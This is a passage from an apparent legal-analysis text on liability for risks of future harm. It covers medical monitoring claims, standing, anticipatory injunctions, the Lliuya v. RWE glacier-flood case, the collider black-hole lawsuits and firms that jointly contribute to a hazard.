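Residents near a plastics plant in Merrimack, New Hampshire, were exposed to PFOA, an industrial chemical that had escaped into the air and groundwater. In *Brown v. Saint-Gobain* (2023), the state's supreme court refused to make the company pay for medical monitoring, holding that the "mere existence of an increased risk" of disease is not a legal injury for this purpose (Insurance Journal, 2023). Delaware's highest court reached the same conclusion later that year in a case about a chemical plant.

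### The Restatement's new rule and the latest decisions

The American Law Institute has sided with allowing claims for medical monitoring without a present physical injury. Its members approved a section on medical monitoring in 2024, and the institute gave final approval to the volume that includes it in May 2025. Members had earlier voted down a proposal to require a present physical injury.

Schwartz and Appel, who represent defendants and oppose the rule, reprint the 2023 draft. It makes a wrongdoer liable for monitoring costs "even absent manifestation of present bodily harm". The wrongful conduct must have exposed the claimant to a significantly increased risk of serious bodily harm and caused the need for tests. Tests must exist that make earlier detection and treatment both possible and beneficial. Those tests must differ from the ones doctors recommend for everybody and be reasonably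 necessary to prevent or reduce the harm. The drafters tightened the wording in 2024 but kept the basic rule for healthy claimants.

The draft sets no minimum probability. In one of its illustrations, a chemical raises a person's chance of cancer from 0.8 percent to 2 percent, which is easily enough to let a jury consider the claim. But a minuscule risk may still be insignificant after it doubles or triples. A doctor would probably reason similarly about ordering a test, which may be worthwhile if it finds one cancer in a hundred patients but not if it finds one in ten million.

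Counts differ on how many states allow these claims. An appendix to the 2024 draft lists 16 states, plus the District of Columbia, that allow or appear to allow monitoring claims without a present injury, and 19 that reject them or appear to. Defense lawyers count 28 that reject them, and K&L Gates' *American Law Institute Vote on Medical Monitoring Could Spur Increased No-Injury Claims* (2023) lists them all, including Georgia and Massachusetts, where the smokers in *Donovan* had no symptoms.

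Georgia's place on that list now looks premature. In September 2024, a fire at a chemical plant released a toxic plume, and officials ordered more than 17,000 people to evacuate. Residents sued for a monitoring program without alleging any present physical injury. In the Georgia Supreme Court's *Bio-Lab, Inc. v. Tartt* (2026), Justice Bethel declined to say whether Georgia law allows such a program. The federal judge hearing the case must first decide whether the residents have alleged any recognized injury, which might be an invasion of property. Alston & Bird's *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (2026) advises defendants to focus on that first step.

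Two recent cases about ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, had opposite outcomes. In one, Edward Smith lived near a plant in Lakewood, Colorado, that uses the gas to sterilize medical equipment. The Colorado Court of Appeals held in October 2025 that an increased risk of disease did not entitle him to sue. Smith also argued that absorbing the gas was itself a bodily harm. According to Dechert's *Colorado Rejects No-Injury Medical Monitoring* (2025), the judges rejected this as a bare conclusion because he had not properly alleged any change in his body's structure or function. The Colorado Supreme Court (2026) declined on August 31 to review the decision, although Justice Hood would have heard the question.

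Lee Ann Sommerville said she had breathed the same gas from a plant in South Charleston, West Virginia, a state that has allowed monitoring claims since 1999. The trial judge described her injury as a mere possibility of cancer. In *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2025), Judge Benjamin, writing for a two-to-one majority of the Fourth Circuit, described it as the exposure itself together with the need to pay for tests now. In May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, which does not mean it endorsed the ruling. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Union Carbide v. Sommerville* (2026) treats the case as a dispute about expert evidence.

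Monitoring claims have become harder to win in New Jersey since *Ayers* gave residents the cost of annual checkups. In 2008, the state's supreme court refused monitoring to users of the painkiller Vioxx because the state's product liability statute did not cover people without a present injury. In January 2026, a federal judge there rejected a monitoring class action over talc, according to Reed Smith's *No Physical Injury, No Damages, Still No Medical Monitoring Class* (2026). The Restatement's new rule may persuade some undecided states, but so far there is little sign of a general move toward it.

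### Standing in federal court

A claimant in federal court must also have standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. Article III of the U.S. Constitution requires an injury that is concrete and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a ruling for the claimant must be likely to remedy it. State courts can set their own rules on standing, so a monitoring claim that is valid under state law might still fail in federal court.

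The Supreme Court took a strict view of future harm in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls to contacts abroad, and some had paid for flights to talk in person. The Court held five to four that they had standing only if the threatened surveillance was "certainly impending", though it acknowledged sometimes accepting a "substantial risk" of harm. The flights did not give them standing either, because people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a speculative danger.

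In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked more than 8,000 people as possible terrorists, drug traffickers or other serious criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court held that those people had suffered a concrete harm. The other 6,300 or so had the same false alert in their files but had not proved that anyone outside the company had seen it, so they could not recover damages for the risk that someone might. Justice Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, and who would ordinarily have no reason to sue.

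*TransUnion* still allows a person at risk to seek an order preventing the harm if the danger is sufficiently imminent and substantial. A lower court, the D.C. Circuit, had already accepted a very small risk in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had challenged a rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A person's lifetime chance of getting nonfatal skin cancer because of the rule was about one in 200,000 by one estimate and one in 129,000 by another. The group had nearly half a million members, so the court calculated that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule. That was enough for standing, although the group lost on the merits.

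As with the polio vaccine, this reasoning depends on many separate risks and is much weaker for a single disaster. If 490,000 people face independent one-in-200,000 chances of harm, as they roughly do with skin cancer, the probability that at least one will be hurt is 91 percent. If the same risk came from one explosion that would hurt all of them or none, that probability would be only one in 200,000. A judge who asks whether someone in the group will probably be hurt would answer yes in the first case and no in the second.

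The same court soon became more cautious, requiring plaintiffs in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), an opinion by then-Judge Kavanaugh, to show both a substantially increased risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm with that increase taken into account. A plaintiff suing over a remote catastrophe would have difficulty meeting the second requirement, even if the defendant's conduct had made the catastrophe a hundred times more likely.

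*Clapper* is also a problem for claims based on the cost of precautions. Sommerville could distinguish her case because the gas had allegedly already entered her body. A family that moves away from a machine that might explode has spent money, but nothing has happened to them yet, and a federal judge could easily treat their moving costs like the flights in *Clapper*.

### Whether being put at risk is a harm

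Philosophers disagree about whether the 980 factory neighbors who stay healthy have lost anything. Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that they have. In her view, people have an interest in living at low risk, separate from their interest in how things turn out, and someone who increases their risk harms that interest. Most people would pay something to avoid a 2 percent chance of disease, and would feel they got what they paid for even if they would have stayed healthy anyway.

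Stephen Perry disagrees. Saying that someone has a 2 percent chance of illness usually means that about 2 percent of some group of similar people get ill. Counting the same person in a different group, such as people with a particular gene, changes the figure without changing the person. If the disease depends on already fixed facts about each body, 980 of the neighbors were never going to get it, and the 2 percent reflected only that nobody could tell which ones.

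Burke's opinion in *Berry* fits Perry's view fairly well, but the courts that allow monitoring have not generally adopted Finkelstein's. They have looked instead for something that has already happened, such as a change in the smoker's cells or the cost of a scan. Judges can therefore agree that risk is not a harm and still disagree about monitoring, because they differ on whether the cost of responding to a risk is a loss in its own right.

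John Oberdiek's account is closer to the concerns behind a duty to warn. He compares imposing a risk to setting a trap on someone's path. Even if the walker misses the trap, a route that used to be safe no longer is, and the walker has fewer acceptable options. On this view, the wrong is a loss of autonomy, not a physical injury. A warning would at least let the walker choose another path, which is why concealing the trap seems worse than setting it openly. But it is hard to put a monetary value on a lost option.

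### Why monitoring does not fit a sudden catastrophe

Most of the requirements for a medical monitoring claim fit a disease that develops slowly. Asbestos can take decades to cause cancer, during which a doctor can examine the people who inhaled it. An early scan may save a life, and its price is known. The people who need it can be identified by where they worked or what they smoked.

None of this is true of people who live near a machine that could explode. Before an explosion, a doctor would have nothing to detect in their bodies, and early diagnosis cannot help anyone the explosion kills. The Restatement's 2023 draft does not require a toxic substance, so in principle it could cover other dangers, but it requires a program of tests that makes treatment more effective. West Virginia's rule is narrower because the claimant must prove significant exposure to a hazardous substance and an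 increased risk of a serious latent disease.

A court can order monitoring after a sudden disaster. *Friends for All Children* arose from the 1975 crash of a military plane carrying orphans out of Vietnam, and the court approved an order requiring Lockheed, the plane's manufacturer, to pay for tests on some of the survivors. But the tests were to find out what the crash had already done to the children, and could not have prevented the crash.

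Before a disaster, the closest counterpart to a medical scan is monitoring the machine. Sensors could measure its pressure, and a siren could give the neighbors time to leave. This might work for a dam that cracks slowly before it fails, but it would help little if a machine gives no sign of trouble. The equipment would also have to be on the owner's property, so a court could not simply order payment of each neighbor's bill, as it can with a scan.

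In *Winnipeg Condominium v. Bird Construction* (1995), a large section of stone cladding had fallen from an apartment building without hurting anyone, and the owners spent more than $1.5 million replacing the rest. Canada's Supreme Court held that the builder could be liable to the owners for the cost of removing a real and substantial danger, even though they had no contract with the builder. The judges saw little sense in making the owners wait until somebody was killed. English courts generally reject such claims.

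Even the Canadian rule involved owners repairing their own building. The machine's neighbors cannot repair it themselves, so they need an anticipatory order if they want someone else to make it safe.

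## Court orders against a disaster that has not happened

A claimant can ask for an anticipatory order, also called quia timet ("because he fears") relief, before suffering any injury. The lack of an injury, which defeated Gordon Berry's claim in Chicago, is therefore not an obstacle. But the claimant has to prove more than a reasonable fear of future harm.

### A paper mill and a heap of waste

Fletcher made paper beside an English river and needed clean water. Upstream, a firm of alkali makers began piling chemical refuse near the bank. Within a few years the heap would start to ooze a foul liquid, and this would continue for forty years or more. The heap had not yet harmed Fletcher, but if much of the liquid reached the river, it would ruin his business.

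In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), Mr Justice Pearson dismissed the claim as premature. He held that a claimant who has suffered no damage must prove both that the danger is imminent and that the damage, if it comes, will be very substantial. He was inclined to require that it be irreparable. He thought that unless the danger was so close that no one could doubt it, claimants should have to show that they could not protect themselves later. Fletcher could not show this, because the alkali makers might keep the liquid out of the river by taking care, and chemists might learn to neutralize it before it began to flow. Pearson left him free to sue again if the danger became imminent.

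This made sense for a slow leak, because Fletcher could watch the heap and return to court with better evidence. But the neighbors of a machine that could explode without any sign of trouble may never get better evidence than they have today.

English judges have since read the test more flexibly. In *Hooper v. Rogers* (1974), a man had cut into a steep slope near a farmhouse, and erosion would eventually undermine the building. The Court of Appeal thought "imminent" meant only that the claim must not be premature. Lord Justice Russell added that the required probability of injury was "not an absolute standard" and depended on what was just between the parties.

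### A landfill above a coal mine

SCA Services ran a hazardous-waste landfill in and beside the village of Wilsonville, Illinois. It buried drums and paper bags of cyanide, arsenic, mercury and other poisons in seven trenches above an abandoned coal mine. The village sued in April 1977. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up and remove the waste. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981).

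The experts had disagreed about how far the ground under the landfill would sink and whether the waste could react dangerously. Nolan Augenbaugh, a mining specialist, poured green dye into a crack on a nearby farm where the ground had sunk, and within 25 minutes the dye ran into a trench about ten feet away. He expected the ground under the landfill to sink too, which would let chemicals into the groundwater. The company's experts expected only shallow sinking that engineers could repair. Arthur Zahalsky, a biochemist, predicted fires, poisonous gas or explosions once air reached the waste, though he could not write out the exact reaction or say when it would happen. An expert for the company said such a reaction was impossible.

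Quoting Prosser, the court held that a judge may stop an activity in advance if it is "highly probable" that the activity will lead to a nuisance, meaning a substantial interference with people's land or with public health. A possibility that is "merely uncertain or contingent" is not enough. The judges found that the village had met this standard even though the experts disagreed. They also refused to defer to the state agency that had licensed the site, because the agency had relied on inaccurate data from the company.

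Zahalsky and a colleague had testified only that an explosion was entirely possible. What the court found highly probable was that the chemicals would escape somehow, whether by explosion, seepage, sinking ground or water overflowing from the trenches. To see why this matters, suppose that each of those four routes had a 40 percent chance and that they were independent. The chance of at least one escape would then be

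1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87 percent

The judges gave no figures, but under their reasoning, a claimant can meet a high standard without proving that any single route to disaster is likely.

The case is weaker authority for a danger that is entirely in the future. Residents had already complained of burning eyes and headaches, and trucks had spilled toxic liquid on the main street. SCA did not deny on appeal that the smells, dust and spills were already interfering with its neighbors, and the court stressed that only the damage was still to come. The owner of a machine that has never troubled anyone could fairly distinguish the case on that ground.

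### Trading probability against severity and time

Justice Ryan agreed with the result in *Wilsonville* but thought the majority's test was too strict for the gravest dangers. Under that test, a one-in-ten chance of poisoning the whole village would apparently not have justified an order. He argued in a separate opinion that courts should require a lower probability of harm when the harm would be more severe, which would bring anticipatory orders closer to the Hand formula.

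Judges have experimented with similar arithmetic for temporary orders, which last only until trial. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner proposed granting one if

P × H(claimant) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

P is the chance that the claimant will win at trial. The first H is the irreparable harm the claimant will suffer if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and the second is the harm the defendant will suffer if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose a family has a 10 percent chance of winning, stands to lose a $1 million house and asks for a delay that would cost the defendant $50,000. The expected harm is $100,000 from refusing the order and $45,000 from granting it, so the judge grants it.

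The Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the effect of Navy sonar on whales. It held that to get a preliminary injunction, a claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely before trial, not just possible. Under that test, a request based on a remote catastrophe fails before the judge compares the losses on each side.

Courts have good reasons to be stricter about orders than about damages. An order takes away the defendant's freedom to act while the danger may still turn out to be imaginary, and the public loses whatever the activity would have produced. Waiting also often brings better information, as it could have for Fletcher, though not when the harm would come without warning. Courts should judge whether a harm is "imminent" by the last moment when an order would still work, which may be long before the harm. If draining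 a dangerous lake takes three years, a flood expected in four years is already urgent.

Claimants have had to prove that a danger exists, even when the feared harm was severe. In *Attorney-General v. Nottingham Corporation* (1904), neighbors of a planned smallpox hospital feared that the disease would spread to them through the air. Doctors disagreed about whether it could, and the judge refused to stop the hospital because the neighbors had not proved that the disease would reach them.

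### Ordering a warning instead of a halt

A claimant might ask only for an order that the defendant warn people. Such an order usually burdens the defendant much less than an order to close, so a judge who compares the hardship on each side should accept weaker evidence for it. The court in *Wilsonville* also said that an order should be no broader than is essential to protect the claimant. Shutting down a plant to save people's lives is hard to justify if a siren would give everyone time to leave.

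But an order to warn compels the defendant to act, and judges are wary of such orders. In *Redland Bricks v. Morris* (1969), a brick company's digging had caused its neighbors' land to slip. The House of Lords set aside an order to restore support to the land, partly because the order did not specify exactly what the company had to do. A judge can describe a siren precisely, but an order to "warn the public about the machine" leaves unclear what the company must say and to whom. In the United States, compelling a disputed message also raises the free-speech problem that California faced over glyphosate.

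The two kinds of order also protect different things. Wilsonville's water commissioner had asked what would go into the landfill, and there was evidence that company representatives had told the village board it would contain no toxic materials. An honest answer then could have helped the village oppose the site, but once the drums were buried, a warning would not have removed the toxic waste.

Stopping a hazardous activity can also be dangerous. The EPA told the Illinois courts that digging up the drums might cause fires, explosions and gas leaks. The judges found it ironic that the village had complained of some of the same dangers, and they ordered the company to dig carefully. An order to warn has fewer such side effects, but a false alarm can do damage that lifting the order would not undo.

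### The lake above Huaraz

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, co-owns a house in Huaraz, Peru. Lake Palcacocha, which collects meltwater from a glacier, is about 25 kilometers away at an altitude of some 4,560 meters. In 1941 the natural dam holding back the lake broke, and the flood destroyed much of the city and killed several thousand people. By 2009 the lake held more than 17 million cubic meters of water, well above its volume before the 1941 flood.

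Lliuya sued RWE, a German energy company. He argued that carbon dioxide from its power stations had helped to melt the glacier and that a fall of ice or rock into the lake could send a wave over the dams. He wanted RWE to pay a share of the cost of protecting his house equal to its share of the world's industrial emissions, which he first put at 0.47 percent and later at 0.38 percent.

A regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. According to Germanwatch (2025), an environmental group, the judges thought the causal link was too vague. In 2017 the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), a higher regional court, decided to hear evidence on the flood risk. Judges and experts traveled to Peru in May 2022, and the court gave its final judgment on May 28, 2025.

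Lliuya relied on § 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners demand an end to interference with their property and seek a court order if they fear further interference. German courts also apply it to interference that has not yet begun. It does not require fault, and it can oblige a defendant to take active steps. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) explains that RWE's past emissions formed the basis of a legal relationship between the parties, so Lliuya's case was not merely theoretical. An American federal court would first have asked whether he had standing.

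During the lawsuit, the Peruvian authorities installed an early-warning system at the lake. Lliuya replied that it might save lives but would not protect his house. He had a point, since a warning only gives people time to leave.

### Why one percent was not enough

To win, Lliuya had to prove a concrete danger. The judges assessed this by how probable the harm was and how soon it might occur, and accepted that a lower probability could suffice when the threatened interest was more important. They limited the inquiry to the next 30 years. German public authorities plan for floods expected once in a century, but the judges thought a claim between private parties needed a stricter limit. They also doubted that anyone could predict conditions at the lake further ahead. They declined to set a shorter period because a flood might destroy the house and perhaps endanger lives.

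The court appointed Rolf Katzenbach, a geotechnical engineer, and Johannes Hübl, a specialist in alpine hazards. They worked backward from the house to find the smallest event that would flood it. At least 1.4 million cubic meters of ice would have to fall into the lake and raise a wave at least 20 meters high. They estimated that such a wave would occur about once in 3,000 years. If an event has the same chance every year and occurs on average once in T years, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

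1 − (1 − 1/T)³⁰

For T = 3,000 years, this is about 1 percent. The experts had earlier said only that T was well above 1,000 years, which gives less than 3 percent.

They also expected the flood to be shallow. Their refined calculations put the water at the house no more than about 20 centimeters deep, moving at up to 1.7 meters per second. They did not think it would threaten the building's stability.

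Lliuya's side thought the danger much greater. Wilfried Haeberli of the University of Zurich said large falls into the lake happen once in a century to once in a millennium. By the same formula, that is a 3 to 26 percent chance of a large fall in 30 years, though not every large fall would flood the house. Haeberli was particularly worried about thawing permafrost, which can loosen rock as well as ice. The court's experts left large rockfalls out of their calculations because they had found no sign of any at the lake in the past 83 years and because the rock there was very stable. Lliuya also wanted to multiply the estimate by two or four to allow for further warming.

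The Oberlandesgericht Hamm accepted its own experts' estimate of 1 percent and dismissed the claim. The judges found that this probability did not create a serious concern that a violation was about to happen. They said the result would be the same with Lliuya's multiplier, which would have raised the estimate to 2 or 4 percent, but did not say what probability would have been enough.

The experts' figure is less solid than it looks because they estimated a once-in-3,000-years wave from about twenty years of records, which contained only five avalanches or slides into the lake. With so little data, a small change in the fitting method can change the estimate greatly. Past frequency is also a doubtful guide if the glacier is changing, which was the basis of Lliuya's complaint. The judges examined the experts' method carefully and found it coherent, but it could not make up for having so few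 events.

The ruling also leaves open whether a 1 percent chance of catastrophe could justify an order. The judges said they had taken into account the interests that Lliuya believed were at risk, but the flood their experts described would have wet the floor and left the house standing. The judges considered a destructive flood less likely than 1 percent. They also assessed the danger to only his property, so the losses of people living closer to the river, who might face a greater danger, did not strengthen his claim. A private lawsuit can make a catastrophe look small because each claimant usually sues over only a small part of the harm.

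### Liability in principle for 0.38 percent

The court never took evidence on whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the flood risk, because the risk was too low. It still explained at length why RWE could be responsible if Lliuya's account was correct.

RWE argued that the glacier would have melted even without its emissions. The judges replied that a cause need not be sufficient by itself. On Lliuya's account, less carbon dioxide would have meant less melting and a smaller danger, so RWE had contributed to the danger as it actually existed.

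German law also asks whether an act was generally capable of producing such a result, judged by what an ideally informed observer in the defendant's position could have known at the time of the act. The judges chose that time because otherwise someone could be responsible for a danger that nobody could have suspected until a century later. They found that a large energy producer could have foreseen global warming and its effects by the mid-1960s. Charles Keeling had been measuring the rise in carbon dioxide since 1958, and scientists had described the likely consequences in a 1965 report to the American president. The judges expected a company of RWE's size to follow the international scientific literature. This test is close to the American idea of a knowable risk, although many American courts would probably have chosen a later date.

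The judges also considered RWE's share large enough to matter, because they compared it with other emitters' shares rather than with total emissions. No single company's share was above 3.6 percent, and RWE ranked 23rd on a list of 81. An ordinary German emits about 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while RWE emitted about 164 million tonnes in 2013. Because of this difference, the judges thought the fear that everyone would sue everyone else was unfounded. How to divide responsibility among many contributors is a separate problem.

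They also rejected two broader defenses. Government permits to run power stations did not oblige a landowner in Peru to put up with the destruction of his house. And a court could still apply the Civil Code while politicians were dealing with climate change.

The court also mentioned *Ingerenz*, the German counterpart of the continuing-risk rule. It did not need the rule, because Lliuya complained about what RWE had done, not about a failure to act afterward. A claimant who wanted a warning might have to rely on *Ingerenz*.

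The judges cited a precedent in which Germany's highest civil court accepted that a vaccination was a legal cause of a death, even though the chance of such a death was below 0.01 percent. A remote probability may therefore be enough to connect an act to a harm that has happened, even though a probability a hundred times higher was not enough here to justify an order preventing one.

Lawyers disagree about how much the court's reasoning on liability will matter. Germanwatch treats the court's 2017 position as the first judicial recognition that large emitters can be liable for climate harm across borders. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that the 2025 discussion of liability was unnecessary to the result and does not bind other courts. The judges did not allow a further appeal, though CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* notes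 that Lliuya could challenge that refusal. According to the Bundestag paper *Klimaklage gegen RWE*, a successful claim of this kind would probably reach the Federal Court of Justice. Until one does, claimants can cite the Hamm judges' reasoning as a careful argument but not as settled law.

### Suing to stop a particle collider

Lliuya could point to an earlier flood that had killed people, but the disaster that Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued over in Hawaii in March 2008 had no precedent. They feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The collider belongs to CERN, a European research organization, but the U.S. government had helped pay for it. Wagner and Sancho wanted to halt American participation until officials had completed a full environmental review.

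Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008) because the federal statute that requires environmental reviews applies only to major federal actions. The United States had contributed $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and did not control it. Gillmor acknowledged that the debate about the danger concerned more than just physicists, but she did not decide who was right.

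The Ninth Circuit affirmed in August 2010, holding that Wagner lacked standing. He had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear did not count as an injury. The judges added that "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth", could not be blamed on the government's failure to write an environmental report. By then the collider had been producing high-energy collisions for about five months.

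The second ground is stronger than the first. An American report could not have stopped a European machine, so a ruling for Wagner would have changed little. The first ground is weaker because a court that must always wait until the destruction of the Earth is more than speculative may never be able to rule. The claim was also closer to a request for information than the headlines made it seem. A review would have required officials to investigate the danger and publish their findings, which is much less drastic than a permanent ban.

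A German woman living in Switzerland argued that Germany, as a member of CERN, had a constitutional duty to protect her life by opposing the experiments. On February 18, 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint because she had not given a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. General doubts about the laws of physics were not enough. The judges said that the severity of the feared damage did not justify relaxing this requirement, since anyone could then block a research project by inventing a terrible enough warning.

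A claimant must offer a plausible mechanism before the court considers the size of the disaster. This requirement partly solves the problem of tiny probabilities and enormous losses, because it excludes invented dangers without setting a numerical cut-off. It helps less when qualified experts disagree about the mechanism.

### The physicists' safety argument

Under some theories with extra dimensions of space, the collider could produce microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected these to evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. But nobody had observed this evaporation, so they looked for a safety argument that did not depend on it.

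Cosmic rays provided evidence that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. These fast particles from space strike the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider can produce. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), John Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programs on Earth, and the planet has survived them.

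Critics noted that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough for gravity to trap it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) replied in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If trapped black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed old stars of these kinds, but astronomers can still see such stars. If they grew more slowly, the Earth would be safe for longer than the sun will last.

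This argument is strong because it relies on a vast number of natural experiments instead of a prediction about a new machine. It is available only where much the same thing has happened in nature for billions of years. A record of 200 safe years of an ordinary human activity would not give a court comparable evidence.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) raised a different difficulty in *Probing the Improbable*. A calculation may show that a disaster is almost impossible, but the calculation could contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

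P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Physicists usually report only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if their argument is sound. Suppose they put it at one in a billion billion. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of error adds a risk of one in ten billion. That is a hundred million times the reported figure, so it accounts for nearly all the risk.

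One of the paper's examples of a serious error is Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. It released far more energy than its designers had predicted because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play no significant part in the reaction.

The formula shows that a judge should not take an extremely small probability at face value, but it does not show that the collider was dangerous. Nobody knows the value of P(X | not A), and a mistake in one argument would not make a disaster likely. Several independent arguments also give much better protection than one, since all of them would have to fail. Once the stated probability is small enough, a judge learns more from careful checking by outsiders than from an even smaller number.

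The German Constitutional Court would probably not have been persuaded, since the possibility of error is a general doubt that applies to every safety argument. Ord and his co-authors could reply that the doubt matters in practice only when the stakes are enormous. Both positions have some merit. The formula is a good reason to check the physics again but a poor reason to stop an experiment, because the argument for stopping could be mistaken too.

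### How a judge could review the dispute

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson took up the practical problem that a judge cannot decide which physicist is right about extra dimensions. If each side simply brings experts, the judge will either defer to the larger group or be frightened by the size of the possible loss. Johnson thought both responses would be a mistake.

He suggested that judges examine how the safety argument was produced. They can ask whether the underlying theory is settled or has recently changed, and whether the scientists have made errors before. They can also ask who chose the reviewers, what the reviewers stood to lose, and whether the organization made it hard to disagree. Courts already investigate similar questions when a company's employees ignore signs of a defect.

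A judge could examine how the argument for the collider's safety had changed and who had made it. Physicists first reassured the public that accelerators could not make black holes at all. When new theories suggested that they might, physicists argued that the black holes would evaporate, and later pointed to the survival of dense stars. Most of the group that wrote the 2008 safety review worked at CERN. A judge could reasonably give more weight to a review by people whose careers did not depend on the machine. None of this makes the physicists wrong, and scientists should improve an argument when someone finds a gap in it.

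Johnson's approach is better at finding reasons for distrust than at measuring danger. Almost any large project has enthusiastic staff and has changed a few of its explanations, so a determined lawyer could make most of them look suspect. A judge who found serious faults would still not know whether the probability of disaster was one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The natural response would be to order an independent review and a short delay while it took place, which requires much less confidence about the science than a permanent ban. In the collider case, the judge would also have needed a defendant that ran the machine and could be sued. CERN ran it but is an intergovernmental organization with broad legal immunity in its member states, and the American agencies that Wagner and Sancho could sue did not run it.

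## When many firms contribute to one hazard

CERN was the only operator of its collider, but many dangers are joint hazards, to which several independent actors contribute. Mills along a river pollute the same water, and power stations worldwide add carbon dioxide to the same air. Each contributor can say that the others are the real problem.

When several firms contribute to one hazard, the people it threatens need to know whether each firm has a duty to warn them, and whether that duty covers the whole danger or only the firm's own share. If no one warns them and the harm occurs, they also need to know who has to pay. A firm that clearly had a duty to warn may still pay nothing if no one can show that its product caused the damage.

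### Five machines in one neighborhood

Suppose five firms each run a machine that could explode and flatten the same neighborhood. Each machine has a 0.5 percent chance of exploding in any year, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one explosion is

1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 2.48 percent

If one firm shuts its machine down, the chance falls to

1 − 0.995⁴ ≈ 1.99 percent

Withdrawing one firm's machine lowers the annual chance of an explosion by about 0.49 percentage points, or a fifth. If an explosion would do $1 billion of damage, the withdrawal prevents about $4.9 million in expected damage a year. The other four machines barely change this figure, so they don't justify the firm taking less care with its own.

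The figure changes if customers still want what the closed machine produced. Suppose the other four firms run their machines harder, and each machine's chance of exploding rises to 0.625 percent. The total is then about 2.48 percent again, and the withdrawal has achieved nothing. If rivals fill only a fraction r of the gap, the withdrawal removes roughly

(1 − r) × 0.49 percentage points

With 90 percent replacement, it is worth about $490,000 a year instead of $4.9 million.

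With pollution, often no single contribution would do the damage alone. Suppose the fish in a river die once the water holds 50 units of waste, and five mills discharge 20 units each. If three mills stopped, 40 units would remain and the fish would live. But if only one stopped, 80 units would remain and the fish would still die, so a court that considered each mill separately would excuse all five.

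### The gun makers' duty

In 1995, relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in a federal court in New York. They said the companies' careless marketing had supplied an illegal gun market. Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot and permanently disabled, joined the suit. According to LexPlug's *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp*, a summary for law students, nobody recovered the gun, and the friend had apparently bought it from the trunk of a car.

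After four days of deliberation, the jurors sent Judge Jack Weinstein a note saying that they were starting to fight and that some felt physically ill (quoted in Baniewicz, 2001, *Is Hamilton v. Accu-tek a Good Predictor of What the Future Holds*). Two days later, they found three manufacturers liable to Fox and his mother for about $4 million. Each company owed only the percentage of the damages that matched its share of the national handgun market, so American Arms, with 0.23 percent, owed about $9,000.

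The federal appeals court asked the state's highest court whether the manufacturers had owed a duty of care in marketing their guns and whether each could be made to pay according to its market share. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals answered no to both. Anyone who might be shot was a possible claimant. A gun usually passed through a distributor, a shop and several later owners, and often a thief, before it was used in a shooting. The court wanted more tangible evidence that these particular companies were a direct link in the chain of causation and could realistically have prevented the shootings.

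*Hamilton* concerned careless distribution, and a warning on the box would not have stopped an illegal sale. The judges left open whether a manufacturer might owe a duty in other cases. A lower New York court later heard such a case, *Williams v. Beemiller*, in which the claimants had traced the gun and could name the companies that had sold it. The New York Appellate Digest reports that the court distinguished *Hamilton*, where nobody had been able to connect a specific manufacturer with the criminals.

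Belonging to a dangerous industry was therefore not enough to create a duty in New York. The neighbors of the five machines would have less trouble with this rule, because each firm knows which houses its machine threatens and no criminal's act comes between the firm and the explosion. They would have more trouble if the hazard threatened everybody and many strangers handled it before it caused harm. In a state that follows § 7 of the Third Restatement, each firm would owe a duty of care by default.

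### Polluted rivers and a warming climate

Courts have been much less forgiving of companies that pollute the same river. In *Blair v. Deakin* (1887), factory owners complained about a dye works upstream. Its owners replied that their waste was too diluted to do harm and that other factories had caused the damage. Mr Justice Kay imagined all the polluters laughing at their victim and saying, "You cannot sue any one of us". He thought a law that allowed this would be most unjust and granted an order against the dye works.

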